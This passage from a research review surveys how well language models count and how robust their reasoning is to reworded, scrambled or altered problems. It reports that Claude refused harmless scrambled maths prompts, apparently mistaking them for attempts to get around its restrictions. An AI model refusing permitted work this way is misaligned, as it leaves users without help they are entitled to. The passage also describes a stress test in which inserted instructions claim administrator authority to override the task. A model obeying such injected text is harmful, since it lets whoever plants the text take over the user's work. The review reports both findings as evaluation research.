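
The capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ. It counts as a boundary only if its ℓ exceeds that of a single constant rate by more than ln n, where n is the number of lengths tested.

A model might get lengths 1 to 12 right except for 7, and lengths 13 to 20 wrong except for 15. Splitting the lengths after 12 gives 11 right out of 12 and 1 right out of 8, so the log-likelihood ℓ is −6.5. Using a single rate of 12 out of 20 gives −13.5. The difference of 7.0 exceeds ln 20, about 3.0, so the capacity is 12. A rule that stopped at the first error would give 6.

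The first-error rule is equivalent to the zero-error horizon here, because each length has only one instance. In 284 of the study's 296 measurements, the model correctly answered a longer sequence than the one it first got wrong, so the first error was usually an isolated slip. The position of the first error also depends on how many lengths are tested. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth length, the first error moved up by 12 items on average, while the majority boundary typically moved by two.

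The model answered every case correctly before the first error, while the majority boundary marks where it stops counting correctly most of the time. That boundary isn't a safe limit for someone who needs exact counts, because the model may have made several errors below it.

Other rules give very different numbers. In the study's first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), a model passed if its average error on 16 sequences of similar length was under 5 percent. An answer of 2,000 when the correct count is 2,100 is within that margin. That rule gave Claude Opus 4 a capacity of 2,176 and GPT-5.4 one of 608, according to the supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*. The current rule gives them 627 and 208. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting objects in images, requires 80 percent accuracy. Several models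 in that study did worse at six or seven objects than at eight to ten, so no single boundary describes their results.

### A short limit and a narrow drop

The median capacity in Dai and Fan's study was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. There are more measurements than models because many models can run with or without reasoning. Wrong answers set the limit in 256 of the measurements. In nearly all the others, the model ran out of output tokens first, so those results are lower bounds.

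Capacity has grown much more slowly than the amount of text that models accept. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median input limit grew about 80-fold. The 2023 median comes from only four models. Newer releases are not always better at counting. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, Opus 4.8 to 133 and Opus 5 to 179. A test that uses only short lists can miss the limit. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was always right on lists of up to 20 items, which is below the capacity of 35 that Dai and Fan give for it.

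The fit assumes two flat rates, so it can't show that accuracy drops suddenly. Dai and Fan therefore tested ten models five more times around each model's boundary and pooled the results. Accuracy typically fell from 80 to 20 percent over a range one tenth the size of the model's capacity. For Claude Fable 5, which has a capacity of 317, this drop came between 313 and 345 items.

A constant error rate can't produce such a narrow drop. Under the formula pⁿ, accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent over a span of exactly twice the horizon length, because ln(0.8/0.2) is twice ln 2. A model with a horizon of 317 would fall below 80 percent at about 102 items and reach 20 percent only at about 736. Even if the error rate grew steadily from zero, the fall would span about 0.96 times the horizon length. The shape of the curve is therefore strong evidence that something other than small, independent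 errors contributes to the drop.

The boundaries were fairly stable across repeated tests. In nine of the ten models, the five new boundaries had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6 percent of the capacity. Tests that started from short sequences varied more, and a single one could differ from the others by 20 to 30 percent. The boundary and the particular wrong answers can together identify a model. Dai and Fan tested eight Claude names offered by a reseller and got nearly identical answers from all of them, although the real models' capacities ranged from 92 to 622. The operator confirmed that a single Claude model was behind all eight names.

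### Errors of exactly one hundred

Beyond the boundary, many wrong answers are off by a fixed amount. Most of these are off by one to five items, but on longer sequences some are 50 too low or off by 100 in either direction. Other answers are round numbers that have little to do with the true count and look like guesses.

The fixed offsets suggest that a model can lose part of a count and keep the rest. Past its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the error didn't come from writing out the final answer. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 attempts, at lengths of up to 479, although its capacity when giving the whole number was about 350. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers and may have dropped the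 hundred during that reasoning. Either way, it had not lost track completely, since guessing would have given the right last digit only one time in ten.

### Changing the symbol or the separator

If a model's counting did not depend on what it counted, it would reach the same number with any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator, none of which changes the correct answer. The table gives the capacities for five of the models.

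| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with § signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 59 | 50 | 18 |

The section sign (§) cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting capacity to about a ninth but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Token count explains little of this. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick counted up to 55 repetitions of "a" but only 5 of "aa".

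The models nevertheless ranked in roughly the same order for each combination of symbol and separator. Differences between models account for 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the choice of symbol and separator accounts for 6 percent. The rest is interaction and noise. The models' share is large partly because the 16 models differ so much in capacity. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39 and 30 percent. The amount is therefore fixed only for a given model and a given way of writing the sequence.

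### Reasoning and notes

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after confirming from the token counts that the off setting worked. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Half of the changes were between a loss of three items and a gain of seven.

Some models changed much more than the median. DeepSeek V3.2 counted to 12 without reasoning and to at least 80 with it. Sixteen of the reasoning models had run out of output tokens, so Dai and Fan repeated those tests with four times as many tokens allowed. The median change rose only from zero to one, but ten of the 16 still had no firm upper limit.

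The models' written reasoning suggests why reasoning so often failed to help. Dai and Fan examined 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers, using a language model to help classify them. In 434, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence or a numbered list and counted that, often stopping at a round number or running far past the end. One model counted to 1,000 before it wrote that it was no longer counting the string in the prompt. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these figures describe the visible text and may not match what the model did internally.

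The same models did much better when they could tie their notes to a place in the text. Dai and Fan gave three of them tasks such as following a chain of words that point to one another or updating a running total line by line. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links and kept totals correctly through at least 320 updates. The gap was even larger for GPT-5 across two studies. It counted identical letters only to 101 but could usually add up more than 2,000 words in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test.

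*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) offers only weak support for the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B had to list records of cities and scores from a long passage and then give the total number of records. It got both the list and the total right in 297 of 300 cases. The support is weak because there were never more than ten records, and this model can count 25 identical letters without reasoning.

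### Copying without counting

Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly, although it could count only to 352. On longer sequences it left out blocks of round-number size, so its copies were 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only to 89 but copied up to 448 items exactly, and beyond that it began to duplicate material.

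Claude Sonnet 5's result is some evidence against the idea that written notes can't help. An exact copy has to stop in the right place, so a model that could number the items as it copied them should be able to count to 448. Adding numbers might disrupt the copying, but the model may also be able to count this way and not do it.

An independent study by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), found that leading models copied random strings almost perfectly but often made long runs of one letter too long or too short. A model can find its place in a random string by matching the last few letters it copied, but in a run of identical letters those match everywhere, so it needs some other way to track its position.

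Guo, Yang and colleagues prove that rounding can make a model lose this information. A calculator that keeps three significant digits and repeatedly adds 4 will get stuck at 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. Similarly, when a model adds up contributions from identical tokens with limited precision, one more token eventually makes no difference to the result. The model then can't detect when the copy is complete, and if it has copied correctly up to that point, it will keep repeating the letter. The proof covers only models that get position information solely from an adjustment to attention that levels off with distance. Many current models encode position differently, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

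They also built a small model that does much better by recording each position as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. These remainders identify every position up to 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, after which they repeat. Trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model copied random and repetitive strings almost perfectly up to about 5,000 letters. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings was under 1 percent. A fixed capacity can therefore produce a sudden drop, but networks built on attention are not inherently limited to a few dozen or a few hundred items.

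*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) confirms that repeated material makes copying harder. All the models it tested became less accurate as strings got longer. But it reports average accuracy over ranges of length, and the longest strings in each range were about twice as long as the shortest. Those ranges are too wide to show whether accuracy fell suddenly.

### The count inside the model

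Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a state, for every token. Dai and Fan examined these states in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in the state at the end of the prompt to predict the true count, and tested it on counts left out of the fitting. Within each model's capacity, the rounded prediction from the early layers was exactly right 69 to 96 percent of the time. By the last layer, that share had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

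Past the boundary, the prediction from the earliest layer examined still rose with the true count, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per additional item in five models and hardly at all in the sixth. The prediction from the last layer fell as the true count rose. No layer's prediction was exactly right more than 11 percent of the time. Some information about the size of the sequence survived, but this method could no longer recover the exact count.

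A model may not use a number that can be read from its states, so Dai and Fan changed the states and checked whether the answer changed.

| Change to the states | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Alter the readable count at the end of the prompt | Almost none in any model |
| Replace the entire last-layer state there with that of another prompt | The first token of the other prompt's answer appears |
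| Shift the count at every item, in the middle layers | Moves by 0.2 to 0.5 per item in three models, hardly at all in the other three |
| Replace the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those of another sequence | Often continues from the other sequence's count in the three models tested |

The second change reveals little about counting, because it has the same effect when a model copies or looks up a number. The last change is more informative. Suppose the text contains 12 items, the new states come from a sequence of 20, and five more items follow. A model that rereads the text should answer 17, while one that continues from the inserted states should answer 25. One model gave exactly the answer expected from the inserted states in 10 of 13 trials, another in 9 of 20, and a third in 7 of 18. These models therefore seem to carry a running count in the states of the most recent items,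 though the evidence covers only three of the six models.

The same method worked on a task in which objects swap places. In Gemma 4 26B, it moved the reported locations towards those of the other history in 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent when Dai and Fan put the model's own states back. With reasoning on, the model reread the list of swaps and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases.

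Smaller models can also fail by overriding a correct count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models with up to seven billion parameters to count ten repeated words. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, although the correct count was readable in its internal states throughout. Venkatesh traced the error to computations in the later layers that overrode this count. With commas between the words, the same model answered correctly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for counting letters within words, and the same problem in models about four times larger.

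These models had the right count but didn't output it, so running out of capacity didn't cause their errors. Dai and Fan found something similar when they mixed the counted symbol with others. Accuracy without reasoning fell to between 10 and 48 percent, at counts well within the models' usual capacity. In three of the six models, a fitted readout gave the exact count more often than the model did. A low counting score can therefore come from losing the count, failing to output it, or difficulty selecting which items to count.

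### Other tasks and long work

If counting drew on a general store of capacity, other work done at the same time should use some of it up. The first version of Dai and Fan's study claimed that it did, but later tests gave this claim little support. In single tests, applying a rule to a row of digits while counting seemed to reduce the capacity of two models by 36 and 28 percent. When Dai and Fan repeated each test five times, the reductions were no larger than those from reading other text of similar length. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still showed a clear effect, losing a third of its counting capacity while following a chain of words. That loss could come from a shared store or from interference between the two tasks.

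Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines as the time a human expert would need for tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 across 27 models. Among the 24 models that also had a general capability score, it was still 0.74 after controlling for that score. Dai and Fan found this correlation by searching 66 benchmarks, but it remains significant after correcting for the search.

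It is less clear that counting capacity helps predict how a new model will do on long tasks. Adding it to the general capability score improved predictions in Dai and Fan's sample, but the uncertainty range includes zero improvement. They state that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long work. Across four releases of Claude Opus, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed at around 600. The later Opus models, whose counting capacity is only 133 to 179, would be a better test, but METR's leaderboard did not include them.

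## The view that models follow familiar wording rather than the rule

Replacing commas with section signs sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting capacity, although the counting method is the same for both. Some researchers take results like this to mean that a model has not learned the rule and succeeds mainly when a problem resembles text from its training. But a change that leaves the rule the same can still make it harder to apply. Someone who knows long multiplication makes more mistakes with larger numbers, and would struggle with a problem with every word spelled backwards. An experiment therefore supports this view only if its changes make a problem less familiar without also making it harder.

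### Ciphers and likely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived the view in *Embers of Autoregression* from the fact that language models learn to predict the next word of Internet text. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They also expected the likelihood of the input to have a smaller effect. The predictions are surprising because they cover tasks with only one right answer, where probability should not matter.

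The main example is the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use this shift in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 2, although decoding works the same way for both. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when the shift was 13, but produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." when the shift was 2.

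To vary the answer instead of the task, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. With the common cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences but 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output fits a coded message, so the last factor, how common the output is, should make no difference. But a model learns the cipher imperfectly. Suppose it has to decode "gvar", which stands for "tine", and puts the first factor at 0.9 for "tine" and 0.1 for "time". If "time" is 1,000 times as common, the odds are 0.1 × 1,000 to 0.9 × 1, or about 111 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained for prediction should behave in a similar way, not that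 models perform this calculation.

The way text is split into tokens is an obvious alternative explanation. GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 words correctly, so it can identify the letters in its tokens. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a coded message splits into more unusual tokens than a dictionary word does.

McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without written steps and claimed only that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that models have no rule. GPT-4 could not have decoded even 13 percent of the shuffled sentences by guessing likely text.

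A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. The effect of task frequency, however, was much smaller than it had been for GPT-4. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task, and differences appeared only when the problems were harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

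The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A model that recalls the familiar case and works out the unfamiliar one would do the same, so using more tokens on rare tasks is not evidence that the model lacks the rule.

### Seven kinds of change

Later experiments changed problems in other ways. The table lists what each kind of change keeps and what else it might affect.

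| Change | Example | What it keeps | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | 12 apples become 340 pears, with a new answer | The steps of the solution | Difficulty of the arithmetic |
| Rewording | "60%" becomes "60 percent" | The facts and the answer | Meaning, if the paraphrase is careless |
| Reordering | The clauses of a logical formula appear in random order | The set of statements | Distance between related statements |
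| Irrelevant addition | A new sentence describes a character as generous | The facts needed for the solution | Length, and what seems relevant |
| Reversible encoding | Every word runs backwards | All the information | Work needed to decode, and the split into tokens |
| Simplified famous puzzle | Two unequal numbers become equal, so the answer is obvious | Most of the wording | The answer, and whether the text looks like a misprint |
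| Missing premise | A shopping problem leaves out a price | The rest of the text | The correct response, which is now to say that there is no answer |

Rewording, reordering, irrelevant additions and reversible encodings don't change the correct answer. The other three kinds of change require a new answer key. Some tests, such as the question families in Humanity's First Exam, combine several kinds.

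*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compares 677 pairs of school word problems that differ only in the characters' names or the format of the numbers. It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the variant. A model with unstable answers will produce some flips even if familiar wording has no effect, but it will also solve some variants after failing the originals. If it solved each version 90 percent of the time, independently, 9 percent of the pairs would flip and another 9 percent would do the reverse. Only an excess of flips over reverse flips suggests that the change itself made a difference.

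### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

The best-known test with new names and numbers is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, four of whom later worked on the company's puzzle study. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants than on the originals. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

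Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models, all of them open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They objected that the original study had not checked whether the drops could be due to chance. The 50 variants of a problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that can't handle the situation in one template will probably fail most of its variants. A mixed model, which is a standard statistical method, allows for this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. For each language model, Długosz and colleagues fitted

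ln(odds of a correct answer) = a + uₜ + bV,

where a is the model's general level and uₜ is an adjustment for template t. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so b measures how much harder or easier the variants are once the template is taken into account. To find out whether b might really be zero, they drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, fitted the formula again, and did this 2,000 times. They called a change significant if fewer than 2.5 percent of these fits put b on the opposite side of zero from the rest.

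Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, which weakens the claim that all the models got worse, but less than it might seem. If new names and numbers had no effect, about one model in 20 would show a significant change by chance. The results for the other 12 also don't show that their accuracy stayed the same. With only 100 original problems, a score of 90 is uncertain by up to six points either way, so the test could easily miss a small drop.

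Długosz and colleagues' other finding is harder to rebut. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. Długosz and colleagues therefore added a measure of number size to the formula, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem. A problem containing 5, 20 and 300 scores 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. With this correction, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. At least part of the decline may therefore reflect harder arithmetic, which would also trouble a person who knew the right steps.

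They also rewrote the worked solutions given as examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of the four rewritten prompts. Długosz and colleagues suggest that these models partly match surface patterns, but the researchers can't rule out an extreme sensitivity to formatting. Either way, the models' success would depend on presentation, much the same weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues had suspected.

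The re-evaluation left out the tests with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic*. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, where they generated arithmetic stories and padded some with 60 irrelevant sentences. In stories with four irrelevant characters, the padding reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 65 to 25 percent and o1's from 40 to 25 percent, even though a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct. Each score comes from only 20 problems, and the drops may be partly due to length, because the padding made the stories much longer.

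### Reversible encodings

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by leaving the mathematics unchanged. They applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American school competition. For example, they reversed the order of words or the letters within each word, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, replaced words with their opposites and defined the replacements, or interleaved two problems and asked for the answer to one. A program confirmed that each transformation could be undone exactly. The prompt included a decoding rule wherever a model needed one.

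The average drop was 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost far more, including 47 percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 53 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong answers and suspect that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around the model's restrictions. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have decoded and solved the problem.

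Accuracy depended heavily on the type of transformation. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words, but the open models did badly when a transformation broke words into separate characters. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65 percent. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must have come from reading the grid. Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answers, not the decoded text, so it is unclear how often a model decoded a problem correctly and then failed to solve it.

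Long outputs also lowered scores, because models could write at most 32,000 tokens and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none, so some of its attempts probably reached the limit.

In a separate experiment without scrambling, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model became less accurate as the number of earlier problems increased. Extra material can therefore reduce accuracy even when a problem's wording stays the same, which is another reason to doubt that unfamiliar wording explains the whole drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant additions.

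### Stronger and weaker versions of a change

Most studies apply each change at only one strength. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven kinds of change, most at five levels of strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote the altered problems, and automatic checks rejected those that had lost needed numbers or changed meaning, leaving 4,473 of 5,673 candidates.

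Golsefid's main score, stability, is the share of correct answers, weighted more heavily for problems whose text changed more. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy on the unaltered problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
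| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| No valid answer | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

The first five changes hardly affected the two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the problem contained padding, while the much weaker Phi-4-mini lost none but had trouble with spelling errors. The less capable models therefore did not all share one general sensitivity to presentation.

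Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's own baseline. For o4-mini, that means accuracy below 78.4 percent. No model collapsed under rewording or changes of layout, but all four did under conflicting instructions. The mildest of these instructions is an added sentence that hints at doing something else, and the strongest claims an administrator's authority to override the task. Unlike a change of font, these sentences can be relevant to what the model should do. A model that obeys them gets the sum wrong but may be following what looks like the user's latest wish.

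The last row covers five kinds of unanswerable question. When a premise was removed, the models recognised that information was missing in 92 to 95 percent of cases, but three of them recognised only 7 or 8 percent of impossible premises. Otherwise, those three mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, recognised 47 percent of impossible premises. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which probably discouraged the models from objecting. GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies to these questions, including its own. Newer models can do much better when a test explicitly offers a way to reject the problem, as Yang and Wang's did.

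### Easy versions of famous puzzles

If models rely on familiar wording, making a well-known puzzle easier might make them do worse. Malek and colleagues tested this with 97 puzzles that are common on the Internet. They changed each puzzle just enough to make the answer obvious, and called the edited versions "unpuzzles".

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can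 never all be the same colour. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair up and all turn maroon.

All ten models did better on the original puzzles than on the easy versions. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3, which fell from 88 to 74 percent, to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (These figures come from the results table, which shows larger gaps than the paper's text does.) People who read the solutions found that o1 wrongly reused material from the original puzzle in 38 of 97 cases. In 22 of those, it reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong. o1 answered the chameleon unpuzzle correctly, but it used a version of the argument about differences instead of pairing up the chameleons.

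A model might treat an unpuzzle as a misprint and answer the puzzle the user seems to have meant. To separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the problem, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
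| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did 5 to 19 points better in the new setting. This is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors, because only the resemblance was supposed to change. But even in the new setting, o1 missed 41 percent of problems whose answers should have been obvious, and a memorised puzzle is a less natural explanation for those errors.

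Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 6 of the 97 original puzzles wrong in the first experiment, but 18 of a subset of 64 wrong in the second. The second experiment must have used new answers or stricter marking, so it is safer to compare scores within each experiment than between them.

### Changing the structure of a problem

Researchers can vary the length, order and wording of a logical formula separately. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) used formulas whose clauses each offer two options, such as "Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team." The model had to say whether all the clauses could be true together and, if so, assign everyone to a team.

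Each clause of the form "P or Q" also means "if not P, then Q" and "if not Q, then P". A formula is contradictory exactly when such steps lead from some statement to its opposite and back. The generator controls the number of clauses that form this contradiction, the number of filler clauses about other people, and the order of all the clauses. The main results came from open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters.

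On contradictory formulas, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 92 percent with five clauses to 40 percent with 100. Adding filler to an unchanged core also reduced accuracy on the three main types of solvable formula. But text length alone didn't determine difficulty, because for formulas built from chains of equivalent statements, a small core with filler could be easier than a large core of the same total length.

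Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy on every type of formula, although their order has no logical significance. The models did better on the shuffled equivalence chains, perhaps because having related clauses together had led them to commit to a wrong structure too early. Moving a single linking clause made no significant difference.

Es-sebbani and colleagues also joined a formula of 50 clauses to a copy of itself with new variable names. A solver could use the repetition to avoid redoing work, but the combined formula was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different clauses. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

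Rewording the problems in six fixed sentence patterns, about subjects such as teams, letters and door locks, gave similar accuracy. When a language model turned each clause into a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy dropped by about 25 percentage points. The stories were longer and less direct, so the models may have had trouble extracting the clauses rather than applying the logic. Some paragraphs may also have misstated their clauses. An automatic checker compared each paragraph with its clause, but if it missed an error in 1 percent of them, about 40 percent of formulas with 50 clauses would contain at least one error. The results for the fixed patterns are easier to interpret, and they count against the view that success depends on familiar wording.

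These experiments keep the rules of logic unchanged, but *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) alters the rules, form and difficulty of ten kinds of puzzle. Its 5,250 puzzles include Sudoku grids with irregular blocks, letters in place of digits, or diagonals that must not repeat a symbol. All 21 models tested, including GPT-5, did worse on the altered puzzles than on the standard ones.

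Many puzzles had more than one change, so Liang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects. It treats the accuracy on a puzzle with two changes as a baseline plus the effect of each change. The table shows the estimated effects on open models' accuracy, in percentage points. A dash means the game had no change of that kind.

| Game | More possibilities to search | More demanding clues | New form | New rule |
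|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | −74 | −2 | – | – |
| Hitori | −43 | – | −4 | – |
| Sudoku | −39 | – | −23 | −14 |
| Kakurasu | −26 | −12 | −8 | – |
| Minesweeper | −25 | – | 0 | −30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | – | −23 | – |

Larger searches usually lowered accuracy the most, which is expected under any account of the failures. The loss from a new form ranged from nothing in Minesweeper to 23 points in Sudoku, though the Sudoku figure also includes irregular blocks, which change the constraints as well as the appearance. For several games, Liang and colleagues also used a language model to measure how unlikely the text of the altered puzzles was. The altered text was less likely than the original in every case, including Hitori, where accuracy hardly changed, so unfamiliar text didn't always lead to many more errors.

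The Minesweeper result looks like the best evidence that models stick to a familiar rule. Normally, the number on a square is how many mines are next to it. Under the new rule, it is how many connected groups of mines are next to it. The altered puzzles came with more clues, and a conventional solver needed fewer decisions to finish them, but the models' scores fell by 30 points. Liang and colleagues infer that simple pattern matching isn't enough to track the groups. But a model also has to work out which mines are connected, and the solver's count of decisions doesn't measure that work. A fairer comparison would use a new rule that takes no more work to check than the old one.

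The errors only partly support the idea that models confuse the rules. In samples of 50 wrong answers from each of four models, misunderstandings and unsuitable solution methods became more common on the altered puzzles. But the most common errors overall were false statements during the reasoning, which a model can make even if it understands the new rule. The samples are small, and AI raters assigned most of the categories by majority vote.

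Liang and colleagues also included puzzles with no solution. The stronger open models usually gave a valid reason when they rejected a puzzle, but MiniMax-M1 often called a puzzle unsolvable without giving a valid reason, much as gpt-oss-120b did with some of the mechanics problems.

### Which sensitivities remain in recent models

New names and numbers in school word problems now cause few errors. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems. About 18 problems went from right to wrong, which implies that about five went from wrong to right. The model was no more stable when it solved the problems by writing and running Python.

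Simple rewording and layout changes also matter less than they did for the models of 2023, judging by Golsefid's results for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leading models of early 2026 could decode most scrambled problems, except when Claude refused, but open models often couldn't. Progress on famous puzzles is less certain. The gap for o3 was much smaller than for older models, but Malek and colleagues tested no models later than those of 2025. The results for logical formulas also don't show whether the best commercial models still depend on the order of clauses.

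Typing errors are a clearer case of a weakness that persists. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors reduced the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode by 14.7 percentage points. That was the largest drop among the leading systems in the study, and larger than for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The tests used 100 questions per task, and the drop was greatest on GSM8K. If the errors changed digits, the recorded answers to some problems may no longer have been correct. Golsefid found no comparable effect for o4-mini, but had discarded problems whose numbers or meaning the noise had changed.

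GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent on the scrambled AIME problems, which look much stranger than a word problem with a few typing errors. The two studies used different questions and settings, but the contrast may arise because a model can undo a stated transformation exactly, while it has to guess what a misspelled word was meant to be. It will tend to guess the more likely word, as GPT-4 did with the ciphers.

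## Whether computational complexity predicts where models fail

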